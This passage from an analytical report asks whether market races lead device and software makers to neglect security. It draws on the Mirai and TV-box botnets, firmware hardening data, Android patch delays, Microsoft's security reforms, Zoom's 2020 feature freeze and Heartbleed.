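Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik were the most common makers of the infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify. The ranking is rough because they could identify fewer than a third of the responses they collected from infected devices, and the results depended on which service answered. Dahua accounted for 36% of the responses from encrypted web pages, while D-Link accounted for 38% of those from file-transfer services.

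Mirai's controllers used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. In September they attacked the French hosting company OVH and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. The attack on Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on it.

On 21 October Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that translated web addresses into the numeric IP addresses computers use. Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think the real target was probably a gaming network, because the same commands also named PlayStation servers. About 71% of the IP addresses that attacked Dyn matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may have taken part. Mirai's most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, with 616 attacks,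 though reports that these cut off much of Liberia are disputed. In late November, the variant that exploited router software caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which quickly fixed its customers' routers through automatic updates.

When Mirai attacked Krebs's site, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, but half of Mirai's targets were in the United States. Few device owners therefore had any reason to complain to the makers.

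The default passwords were a design choice, not bugs that another month of testing would have caught. Using the same password on every unit lets a factory install identical software on all of them and print the login in the manual. Giving each unit a different password requires an extra production step and a separate label. The shared password saves only a little money, but a maker that competes on price and easy setup has a reason to use it no matter how much time it has before release.

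### Botnets in 2025 and 2026

Many recent botnets consist of TV boxes, which connect a television to streaming services and run a version of Android. Some boxes arrive already infected. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes three ways the BADBOX 2.0 malware got onto Android devices: it was in the firmware at purchase, the device downloaded it when first switched on, or the owner installed an infected app from an unofficial store.

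The Kimwolf botnet took over millions of TV boxes and was launching record denial-of-service attacks around January 2026. It spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. A flaw in these services let attackers reach other devices on those home networks. The botnet shrank and split into smaller pieces after the security firm Synthient published its research and dozens of proxy companies fixed their systems.

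In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports Google's conclusion that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had installed the malware itself and sold criminals access to the boxes. Google required makers to pass security tests, but Videostrong loaded the malware just after the owner first turned the box on. The same malware was in karaoke machines, advertising screens and devices for remote healthcare. Synthient also found it in MECOOL-brand boxes sold by Skyworth, a publicly traded company. Google expected the operation to cut off at least 10 million other compromised devices, because Videostrong's criminal customers also spread their software in other ways.

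The same month, The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reported another TV-box botnet with an estimated 100,000 or more devices active daily.

XCPE was more than twice as large as Mirai at its peak, but this isn't evidence that device makers have become more careless, because Videostrong's malware was a source of income. A maker that earns money from a box after selling it can charge less, so price competition may encourage the practice, but a race to release first doesn't explain it. There is no evidence of what Videostrong's managers were thinking.

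### Haste, price or inherited code

If makers left out protections because they were in a hurry, they should have added many of them later, when they had more time. Almost none did. Switching on a compiler protection is also quick, and Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019) quotes the view that it is "very easy to do". The maker still has to test the result, but testing can't explain 15 years without progress.

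A longer race could still fit the evidence, since if a maker constantly releases new models, its programmers may never return to the old ones. Daniel Nussko, a security tester, lists short product lives among the causes of poor device security, along with strong competition and the cost of security (Nussko, in *Large-scale Security Analysis of IoT Firmware*). He bases this on experience rather than data. None of the firmware studies has release calendars or internal records, so none can show that competition led any maker to release a device sooner.

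There is better evidence that makers inherited the problem. Yu and colleagues found that only 8.9% of the programs in a maker's firmware were unique, so an average program appeared in about 11 images. More than 11,000 programs appeared in products from several vendors, and most protections were even rarer in these. Makers also typically used five-year-old versions of Buildroot, a popular free tool for assembling firmware that didn't fully support stack canaries until 2013. The kernels they built into firmware were already more than five years old on average. One maker told vom Dorp and Helmke that its choice of kernel ultimately depended on the chip supplier's kit. They replied that this only moves the problem to the supplier.

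Reusing old code saves time, so haste may be one reason makers do it. Yu and colleagues suspect that makers also reuse code because it has already proved reliable on the device. They deliberately didn't contact the makers, so this is also a guess.

Their figures for individual makers allow a rough test of price.

| Maker | Main products | Programs checked | Stack canary | RELRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
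| AVM | Home routers | 5,000 | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Netgear | Home routers | 173,900 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| ASUS | Home routers | 273,200 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Linksys | Home routers | 17,100 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| D-Link | Home routers | 15,900 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Phicomm | Home routers | 1,900 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| QNAP | Network storage | 296,000 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Synology | Network storage | 1,375,400 | 43.6% | 36.7% |
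| Moxa | Industrial network equipment | 32,000 | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| OpenWrt | Free router software | 191,200 | 0% | 0% |

Netgear and ASUS sell some expensive routers, yet their programs had hardly more protection than D-Link's. Mirai's password list also included defaults for Axis cameras, Panasonic printers and Xerox printers, none of them bargain brands. Poor security therefore isn't limited to cheap devices, and AVM's figures show that a company can protect home routers. Price may still matter for the cheapest hardware. On a small test computer, all five protections together made programs about 11% slower and 17% larger, which matters on a device with a weak processor and little storage.

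OpenWrt is a useful comparison because volunteers give it away, so it has no profit margin to protect and no sales to lose by releasing late. Its programs still appear to lack the same protections. However, finding none in 191,200 programs is suspicious and could mean that the researchers' method failed to detect protections in OpenWrt.

Moxa, QNAP and Synology, the three companies in the table that don't mainly sell home routers, did much better than most of those that do. Moxa was also the only maker whose firmware consistently gained protections over time. It sells to industrial customers, who are more likely than households to ask about security. QNAP and Synology sell devices that store people's files, so a break-in hurts the buyer directly. These results fit the idea that makers take more care when buyers demand it, but three companies are too few to establish it, and QNAP often removed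 protections in later versions.

Early and late entrants look similar. D-Link and Linksys were selling home routers by about 2000, and Phicomm's firmware in the sample dates from 2016 to 2018. All three protected less than 1% of their programs with a stack canary, although Phicomm's figure comes from only eight images. If a rush into a new market were the main cause of weak protection, the established companies should have improved on the newcomers' security once their market positions were secure.

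None of these studies compares makers that were liable for attacks with makers that weren't, so they can't show whether liability would have changed any of this. They do suggest that device makers neglected security because they inherited old code and most of their customers never asked about security, and that both reasons would have remained without a race.

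## Comparisons of phone makers that share the same software

Android phones allow a fairer comparison than routers do, because Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and dozens of rivals all start from the same code. Google publishes that code for free, and each phone maker adds drivers for its hardware, its own apps and its own menus. If two makers' phones differ in security, the likely reasons are what each maker or its chip supplier added and how fast the maker passed on fixes. By contrast, Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, and no other company sells phones that run it.

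The studies below are evidence about flaws and exposure, the second and third links in the claim. None of them recorded whether a rival made a phone maker release a phone sooner.

### How many phones were exposed

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. The app recorded the Android version each device ran each day. The researchers compared these versions with a list of 11 critical flaws that affected Android devices from every maker.

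The researchers counted a device as insecure on a given day if its software version had one of the flaws and it had received no update that might have fixed the flaw. They excluded devices that had received an update that might have contained the fix. On average, 87.7% of the remaining devices were insecure between July 2011 and July 2015. Devices received an average of only 1.26 updates a year.

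Exposed phones had not necessarily been hacked, and Google's app store screened out many malicious apps. But the devices in the sample ran newer versions of Android than Android devices in general, so true exposure may have been higher. Google partly funded the study, according to Android Authority's *Study finds 87% of Android devices are insecure* (2015).

Thomas and colleagues also gave each maker a score out of ten:

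score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of the maker's devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version the maker has shipped on any device, and m is the average number of known flaws the maker has not fixed on any device. For LG, the three parts are 0.88, 0.99 and 2.10, which add up to 3.97.

| Maker | f | u | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Nexus devices | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
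| LG | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 3.97 |
| Motorola | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 3.07 |
| Samsung | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| Sony | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 2.63 |
| HTC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.63 |
| Asus | 0.20 | 0.51 | 6.01 | 2.35 |
| Symphony | 0.00 | 0.08 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Walton | 0.00 | 0.09 | 6.00 | 0.27 |

The ranking is rough. On m, a maker gets credit for a fix as soon as one of its models has it, which favours makers with many models, such as Samsung. Some makers' scores may also include devices they built for Google, such as LG's Nexus 4 and the Asus Nexus 7.

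A comparison of two Samsung-built phones from the same year is more informative. The Galaxy Nexus, which Google updated, scored 4.71 and was free of known critical flaws half the time. The Galaxy S II, which Samsung updated itself, scored 2.27 and was free of them 22% of the time. Nexus buyers may have been more eager to install updates, but the gap suggests that the company in charge of updates mattered more than the one that built the phone.

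### What makers add

Makers change Android partly to make their phones stand out from competitors'. In *The impact of vendor customizations on Android security*, Wu, Grace and colleagues (2013) traced the sources of vulnerabilities in ten phones, two from each of five makers. On average, 60% of the vulnerabilities came from the makers' own changes, according to a summary by the researchers' university, *Many Android Vulnerabilities Can Be Traced to Manufacturer Modifications* (NC State, 2013).

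Rivalry can therefore add flaws even when it doesn't change a release date. But extra code doesn't always make a phone much less safe. Tom's Guide's *Most Android Security Flaws Come from Phone-Maker Apps* reports that Sony added hundreds of apps and still kept its phones about as safe as Google's. Ten phones are also a small sample, and the 60% figure doesn't show whether phone makers' code had more flaws per line than Google's.

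Google tries to limit the damage with security rules that makers must follow to use the Android brand. In *Trust, But Verify*, Possemato, Aonzo and colleagues (2021) checked 2,907 firmware images from 42 makers, dating from 2010 to 2020. They compared each image with a clean build of the Android version the maker had started from. About 20% of the images broke at least one mandatory rule, including 11 of Google's own.

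Most of the violations involved SELinux, the part of Android that restricts what each program may do. Google supplies a list of permissions that makers must never grant, and the software that builds the phone's system stops with an error if a maker's settings conflict with the list. But this check runs on the maker's computers, and the maker can delete the rule that caused the error. Between 2% and 16% of images based on Android 5 to 7 had settings that conflicted with the list, compared with 62% to 86% of those based on Android 8 and 9. Google had redesigned SELinux for Android 8, so some of the increase may come from makers struggling to adapt their old settings.

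Deleting a rule is quicker than redesigning the feature that breaks it, so a deadline might encourage the kind of shortcut found in these images. Possemato and colleagues think most makers act in good faith but some got around the rules for convenience. In one image, an outdated tool for recording network traffic started with full privileges whenever the phone was switched on, and attackers could reach it remotely. Developers use such tools for testing and may have forgotten to remove this one. The makers also run Google's certification tests themselves, which helps explain how so many violations got through.

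### The path of a fix

A fix for an Android flaw may come from Google, a chip maker or the developers of Linux, on which Android runs. Google lists fixes in a monthly bulletin. The phone maker then adapts them to each model and tests the result. Some network operators also approve the update before the user installs it.

Three newer studies measured parts of this path. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) collected about 367,000 update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) matched 3,676 flaws in phone chips and their software with 6,866 phone models. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed fixes for Linux flaws into Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10.

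| Step | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a flaw to the chip maker's patch | Often over 90 days at Qualcomm and Samsung | Klischies and colleagues |
| Chip maker's announcement to phone update | Median of 71 days; 5% took over 266 | Klischies and colleagues |
| Linux fix to Google's shared Android code | Median of 21.5 days where Google had applied the fix | Shehada and Qian |
| Linux fix to Pixel phones | Median of 181 days in eight cases | Shehada and Qian |
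| Google's bulletin to Samsung's update | Average of 25, 42 or 62 days, depending on the model's level of support | Acar and colleagues |
| Extra delay on operators' versions of Samsung phones | About 3 days | Acar and colleagues |
| First phone of a model with the update to half of them | 30 days | Thomas and colleagues |

These delays overlap and come from different years, so they can't be added to get a total. Elsewhere in their paper, Klischies and colleagues give 52 days instead of 71.

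The last row is the main evidence that phone makers, rather than users, were delaying fixes in 2015. Once a new version appeared on one phone of a model, half the phones of that model had it within 30 days. But across all models, a new version of Android took 350 days to reach half the devices.

These measurements depend heavily on the starting point. Acar and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, measured from the publication of Google's bulletin, which Google itself schedules, and found that Pixel phones received every monthly update without delay. Shehada and Qian measured from the time the Linux fix became public, when attackers could begin studying it, and found a median delay of about six months. In nine further cases, the Pixel still had no fix when they stopped checking in September 2026. Their sample is small and includes only flaws that they had shown to be usable in an attack.

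Some fixes may never reach phones. Klischies and colleagues found that about 40% of the chip flaws they could check did not appear in any phone maker's update log. Makers may have fixed some of these flaws without listing them, but phone owners cannot tell whether they did.

### Why old models wait

*Sell First, Fix Later* assumes that a patch costs the same however many copies a firm has sold. That is less true of Android, because a maker has to adapt and test each update for every model. If this costs $50,000 per model, a maker with 2 million users of a single model pays 2.5 cents per user, while a maker with 2 million users spread over 40 models pays $1 per user. A maker that competes by launching many models therefore makes its own updates more expensive. Acar and colleagues estimate that Samsung, with 402 devices and many versions for particular countries and operators, would have to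 prepare about 20,000 variations of each update.

The maker also earns little from this work. The owner of an old phone has already paid for it, and may buy a new one sooner if the old one stops getting updates. Better support could attract future buyers, but buyers can't tell which phones will get updates, which is why Thomas and colleagues call Android security a market for lemons.

Samsung's schedule fits these incentives. Its phones typically started with monthly updates, moved to quarterly ones after about three years and then to two a year, and the delays grew at each stage. The number of updates also varied by country. During three years of supposedly monthly support, Samsung devices in Luxembourg, Russia and Switzerland received 38 or 39 updates, while those in Jamaica, Ecuador and Paraguay received 15 or 16.

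A phone quickly becomes riskier once its maker stops updating it. Acar and colleagues matched phones' last Android versions and chips with published flaws and estimated that an average device accumulates 382 unpatched flaws, about 50 of them critical, within two years of its last update.

### From Stagefright to seven years of updates

In July 2015 researchers disclosed flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video and audio. An attacker who knew a phone's number could exploit them by sending a multimedia message, sometimes before the owner opened it. Hundreds of millions of phones were vulnerable, and most had no quick way to get a fix. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) confirms that Google began its monthly security bulletins in August 2015. Samsung and LG also promised monthly patches. Given the timing, the Stagefright disclosure is the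 most likely trigger for these changes.

Android phones also began to display the date of their latest security patch. Buyers and reviewers could then compare makers on this one aspect of security, which slightly reduced the lemons problem.

Delays shrank afterwards. Xiaomi took 163 days to release the fixes in Google's December 2018 bulletin, but averaged 38 days in 2022 and 25 in 2023. These figures cover only the updates that Xiaomi released, however, and the Xiaomi devices in the data received on average three security updates over 170 days. A maker can release its few updates quickly and still leave customers exposed for most of a phone's life.

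Google also made updates easier to produce. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, separated the core system from makers' drivers and other additions, so makers could update one without rewriting the other. From Android 10, Project Mainline let Google update some parts of the system directly through its app store. The Samsung phones that received the most updates were all released after Treble, but they were also expensive models that Samsung would have supported well anyway. Treble did not help phones already sold. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that in May 2019 about a billion Android devices were running versions that no longer received security updates.

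Makers later began to compete on how long they would support a phone. In October 2023 Google promised seven years of updates for the Pixel 8, and in January 2024 Samsung promised the same for the Galaxy S24. The three-month gap suggests that Samsung was responding to its rival, although the EU had also adopted a rule on minimum update periods by then. Competition for buyers can evidently lengthen support once makers can advertise it, but it may do less for cheap phones, which makers sell mainly on price. Nobody can confirm before 2030 that Google has kept its promise in full.

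### Delays in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google began releasing most Android fixes quarterly and only the most urgent ones monthly. Slashdot's *Google Shifts Android Security Updates To Risk-Based Triage System* reports that the bulletin had no fixes in July, six in August and 119 in September. Makers now get several months' private notice of the quarterly fixes instead of 30 days. This should help the many makers that, according to Android Authority, patch their cheaper phones only every two or three months.

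The change also makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a maker needs 60 days to prepare an update. With 30 days' notice, it releases the update 30 days after the bulletin. With 90 days' notice, it can release the update on the day of the bulletin, and its measured delay falls to zero. But its customers then get the fix 90 days after Google told the maker, instead of 60, and an attacker who obtains the private notice has more time to use it.

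Recent delays still vary widely. Samsung was sending the October 2026 patch to its Galaxy S26 phones by 9 October, within days of Google's bulletin (Diaz, 2026, *Galaxy S26 users get a tame October patch after One UI 9*). But Arntz (2026), in *Google issues Android security updates*, warned that many other Android users could not get the fixes immediately. Updates to Google's own phones can also be late. Pixel owners on the US operator T-Mobile reportedly received November's patch only with December's, a much longer delay than the operator average of three days (Diaz, 2026, *Missing Pixel security patches?*). In July, Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 6 and Pixel 7 Updates are Missing*, found that updates for those two series no longer followed the expected schedule, although Google still supported the phones.

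### The cost of a single supplier

Apple avoids much of this chain because it can send an update to every supported iPhone itself. Klischies and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Apple and Microsoft had a fix ready on the day the flaw became public for 76% to 78% of the flaws in their operating systems. Apple can keep a flaw quiet until the fix is ready, while Android chip makers often announce flaws before phone makers have an update, so these figures don't show that Apple writes fixes faster. Users still benefit from having the fix ready that day, because attackers get less time to work from the announcement.

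Apple's advantage may come from something other than the lack of rivals on the same system. Apple also sells a few expensive models, which keeps the cost of each update per phone low, and it competes with Android makers for customers. In slides for their 2015 talk, Thomas and colleagues only hypothesized that Apple's model is more secure.

Relying on one supplier also has a drawback, which is clearest for browsers. Apple long required every iPhone browser, including Chrome and Firefox, to use WebKit, the engine behind its own Safari. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, points out that iPhone users therefore could not switch to a browser with a different engine while they waited for a security fix, as Android users can. They also had to wait for an update to the whole operating system, much as Windows users once did for Internet Explorer. Chrome on Android can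 update separately from the operating system. Apple began to allow other engines in the EU in March 2024, under a new competition law.

The objection is sound, but most people probably lose little protection. Few users follow news about browser flaws, and many flaws become public only when the fix comes out, when installing it is easier than switching browsers. The larger harm may be that other browser makers could not offer iPhone users a safer engine, so Apple had less reason to improve its own. On ordinary computers, Chrome's sandbox put pressure on rival browser makers to improve their security.

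Phones from different brands can still share flaws, because four companies make the chips for 99% of Android phones. The median flaw in MediaTek's chips affected 652 models.

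## Before and after security disasters

Google began its monthly Android bulletins within weeks of the Stagefright disclosure, which suggests that a public failure can change a company's habits quickly. Because disasters have dates, researchers can compare what a firm did before and after. The comparison is difficult because other things change around the same time, including how much competition the firm faces. Microsoft has the longest record, with one reform after 2001 and another after 2023.

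### Four worms

A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). It entered through IIS, Microsoft's web server. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September and spread through IIS, email and shared folders. CERT/CC (2001) told owners of infected machines that the only safe remedy was to erase the disk and reinstall everything.

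| Worm | Date | Target | Age of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | IIS | About a month |
| Nimda | September 2001 | IIS, Internet Explorer, shared folders | Up to 11 months |
| Slammer | January 2003 | SQL Server, a database | Six months |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Windows 2000 and Windows XP | Under four weeks |

Microsoft had released a patch before each of these attacks, so slow patch releases were not the main problem. Many owners had not installed the patches, and some did not know they were running a web server, because Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default.

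Customers now had a reason to leave Microsoft. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised businesses to look at rival web servers such as Apache and iPlanet, and The Register (2001) reported that Gartner had lost faith in Microsoft's ability to fix its own server, IIS. Within about two weeks, the Windows division was already reviewing its security programs and calling key customers, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001).

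### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002, four months after Nimda, Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that security now came before new features. The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). The memo was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) judged it more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the top of the company.

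Steve Lipner, one of Microsoft's security managers, recalled in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the company trained about 8,500 people in late January. In February, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002), the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system and reviewed the existing code. A month of work by 8,500 people is about 700 person-years. Microsoft released the system in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

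The halt came late in that product's development, when the features were already finished. Microsoft then spread the same work over the whole life of a product and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the steps:

1. During planning, a central security team assigns an adviser to the product.
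2. During design, the developers list what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what would stop the attack. They also switch off features that few people need.
3. During coding, tools scan the program for known kinds of mistake and feed it malformed input to see whether it fails.
4. During testing, developers review old code as well as new code.
5. Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team carries out a final review.

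The last step, the review, matters most for a product race because developers facing a deadline were no longer the only judges of their own work. But it did not remove the pressure, since it described the risk to senior managers rather than giving a simple pass or fail, and they could still decide to release.

According to a timeline in eWeek, Microsoft formalized the SDL in January 2004, more than two years after Nimda, and made it mandatory for most software that connects to a network or handles personal data. Users had to wait even longer, and MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that several years would pass before even half of Microsoft's server customers had a system built under the new rules. Slammer and Blaster hit the older products that most people still used. The flaw behind Blaster was also in Windows Server 2003, so the reviewers had missed it during the halt.

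### Testing Microsoft's numbers

Days after the memo, in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack warned that progress in trustworthiness is harder to measure than progress in performance or features. Microsoft measured it by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes with its patches. A Microsoft engineer's blog post gives these figures from early 2004:

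| Product | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days of each, critical or important bulletins only |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

The Windows comparison is the weakest of the three, although it has the largest numbers. Few customers ran Windows Server 2003 in its first year, so attackers had less reason to study it. One bulletin can also cover many flaws, and combining them became easier when Microsoft moved to monthly patches in October 2003. In April 2004 a single Windows bulletin fixed 14 flaws. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it graded those bulletins afterwards. Turning a feature off by default protects most users without removing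 its flaws, and those flaws may then get lower ratings and drop out of a count of serious bulletins.

Other changes in how hard people looked for flaws strengthen the case that Microsoft's security improved. The worms drew far more attention to its products, which should have raised the later counts of flaws. The two Windows versions also shared much of their code, so people who studied the old one would have found flaws in both.

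eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports a later count of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. The ratio between them had fallen from 4.4 to 2.6. If both counts followed the same rules, Windows 2000 gained 22 bulletins between the two counts and Windows Server 2003 gained 15, a much smaller advantage for the newer system than the first figures implied.

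SQL Server is a better test. Microsoft released Service Pack 3 about a week before Slammer struck, so people almost certainly searched the product harder for flaws afterwards, yet the number of security bulletins fell from 13 to 3. If bulletins had kept arriving at the same rate, chance would split the 16 at least this unevenly in Microsoft's favour only about 1% of the time. Old code also doesn't usually improve this fast by itself. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, the number of flaws found in the original code took almost four years to halve.

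IIS, the product that had caused most of the trouble, also did well. Lipner and Howard report one security bulletin for the new version in its first two years, for a component that was not installed by default. Attackers had plenty of practice with IIS by then, and a web server is easy to reach.

The reform very probably made these server products safer, but by less than the drop from 40 to 9 suggests. It did not reach everything Microsoft made, as Internet Explorer's poor record in 2006 shows.

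### Whether reform had to wait for victory

By 2002 Microsoft had beaten Netscape and had more than 90% of the desktop market. It paid wages for a month without new code and accepted some delay, but few desktop customers had an alternative. Anderson's theory predicts this order of events. The worms may have affected only the timing of the reform, because Microsoft's victory had already made it possible to pause development without losing many customers.

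However, beating Netscape was not enough by itself to prompt such an effort. Netscape had stopped being a serious threat by about 1999, and Microsoft did nothing comparable for the next two years.

Microsoft also hadn't won every market. Apache ran more websites than IIS, and Gartner was telling IIS customers to consider leaving. Gates also tied the memo to .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, which had to compete with Java. He wrote that people would not be willing or able to use the company's other work unless they could trust the platform. Some of the pressure to reform therefore came from rivals, in markets where business customers had just learned how much harm insecure software could do them. In 2002 Microsoft's market position was strong enough that it could stop work for a month, and worry about rivals gave it a reason to do so. One company's history isn't enough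 to tell which mattered more.

### A known flaw during the cloud race

A decade later Microsoft was behind again, this time in cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and software over the internet. Amazon led the market, and Satya Nadella, who became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014, staked the company's future on catching up.

In 2024 ProPublica published an account by Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist who had found a weakness around 2016 in a product that let employees log in once and then use all their work programs. A server in the customer's own office confirmed each employee's identity by signing a digital token with a secret key. An intruder who took over that server could copy the key and forge tokens for anyone, including the most powerful users. The cloud service would accept the forged tokens and record what looked like ordinary logins. Requiring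 a second proof of identity didn't help, because a forged token could include a claim that the user had already given it.

Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent fix. According to Harris, a product manager refused, partly because a warning would alert attackers. The manager also said that turning off the login would inconvenience federal employees, who logged in with smart cards, while Microsoft was pursuing a huge Pentagon cloud contract, and would give up an advantage over its rival Okta, whose users had to log in twice. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into US government agencies in the SolarWinds attack, using forged tokens in some of the break-ins. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

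Other former employees described incentives that fit this story. One said that people were promoted for releasing new features in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but not for fixing security bugs. Harris's former supervisor said that teams did whatever it took to win new markets, because customers tend to stay with the product they buy first. This matches Anderson's argument about switching costs.

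Harris's account is a recollection, and Harris now works for a competitor. But three colleagues remembered hearing about the dispute at the time, a New York police official confirmed receiving Harris's warning, and Microsoft did not dispute the details. Still, Microsoft might have left the flaw unfixed even without a rival. Its security response team had already turned Harris down on technical grounds, because an attacker first had to break into the customer's own server. When the security firm CyberArk described the same weakness to researchers from several companies in 2017, most of them were not concerned either. Microsoft also told Congress that attackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases it had identified by then.

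Despite those doubts, this is some of the most direct evidence that rivalry can harm users. Rivalry delayed a remedy for a product already on sale, so the harm did not depend on changing a release date.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished an automatic replacement system. A second mistake let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open business and government ones. At the end of the inquiry Microsoft still did not know how the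 hackers had obtained the key.

The State Department used detailed logs to detect the break-in before Microsoft did. Microsoft sold those logs only with a more expensive plan. The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had moved away from the priorities in Gates's memo. It advised managers to consider postponing new features until security had substantially improved.

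This may partly be a case of reform wearing off under competitive pressure, but the Board did not trace the decision about the keys to any competitor, and the outage suggests that Microsoft was worried about keeping its service running. Managers evidently have some choice about security even in a race, since Amazon and Google were in the same one and had better protection. After being hacked in 2009 in a campaign that security firms link to the same group, Google rebuilt its login system so that, where possible, it records every token it issues and can reject any others. Google was further behind in the cloud market than Microsoft, so it had at least as much reason to hurry.

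Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the break-in. Nadella later told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had. By April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of labour, more than 40 times the labour spent during the February 2002 halt. This time Microsoft kept adding features, many of them for AI, during the security work. The main complaint in Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* is that there was no halt.

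The results so far mostly measure work done. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of its user and device pairs, and that it has shut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. The company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. These changes close routes that attackers have used, but the figures don't show how often attackers still get in. In July 2025 hackers got around an incomplete patch for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organisations. The Board can't check whether its advice worked, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

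### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom, a video-meeting company, had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers began breaking into meetings. Researchers found that the encryption Zoom called "end-to-end" was not, because Zoom held the keys and could have decrypted the calls. New York City told its schools to stop using the product.

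On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved the engineers to security and privacy. Within days Zoom required passwords for more meetings and made hosts admit each guest by default. Stronger encryption followed within two months. Real end-to-end encryption took until October, well after the 90 days, and users had to turn it on.

Rapid growth exposed Zoom's problems more than it caused them. In a complaint that November, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Zoom had made misleading claims about encryption since at least 2016. It also alleged that in 2018 Zoom had secretly installed a small web server on Mac computers to get around a safety prompt in Apple's browser. The prompt added one click, and Zoom won customers from older rivals by making meetings easy. When a researcher revealed in July 2019 that the server could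 let a website pull someone into a call with the camera on, Zoom at first defended the design. It removed the server after a public outcry but did not stop work on features until a much larger scandal.

The FTC settlement required Zoom to run a security program, check its software updates for flaws and submit to an outside assessment every two years. It included no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against it. The settlement cannot have caused the halt, which came months earlier, but it may have helped the changes last.

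Zoom is the best counterexample to the idea that firms reform only after they have won. It stopped adding features at the height of a race, while Microsoft and Google were both promoting their own meeting software. Schools and employers were choosing a product that month and had read the headlines about Zoom's security, so for a short time security was the feature customers cared about most. Zoom also had more new users than it could easily handle, which made pausing less risky than it would have been for a struggling company.

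### Heartbleed, a disaster without a sales race

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It was neglected even though its developers weren't racing competitors to release a product, which suggests that product races aren't the main cause of neglect.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw was in a feature that checks whether a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or secret keys. Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

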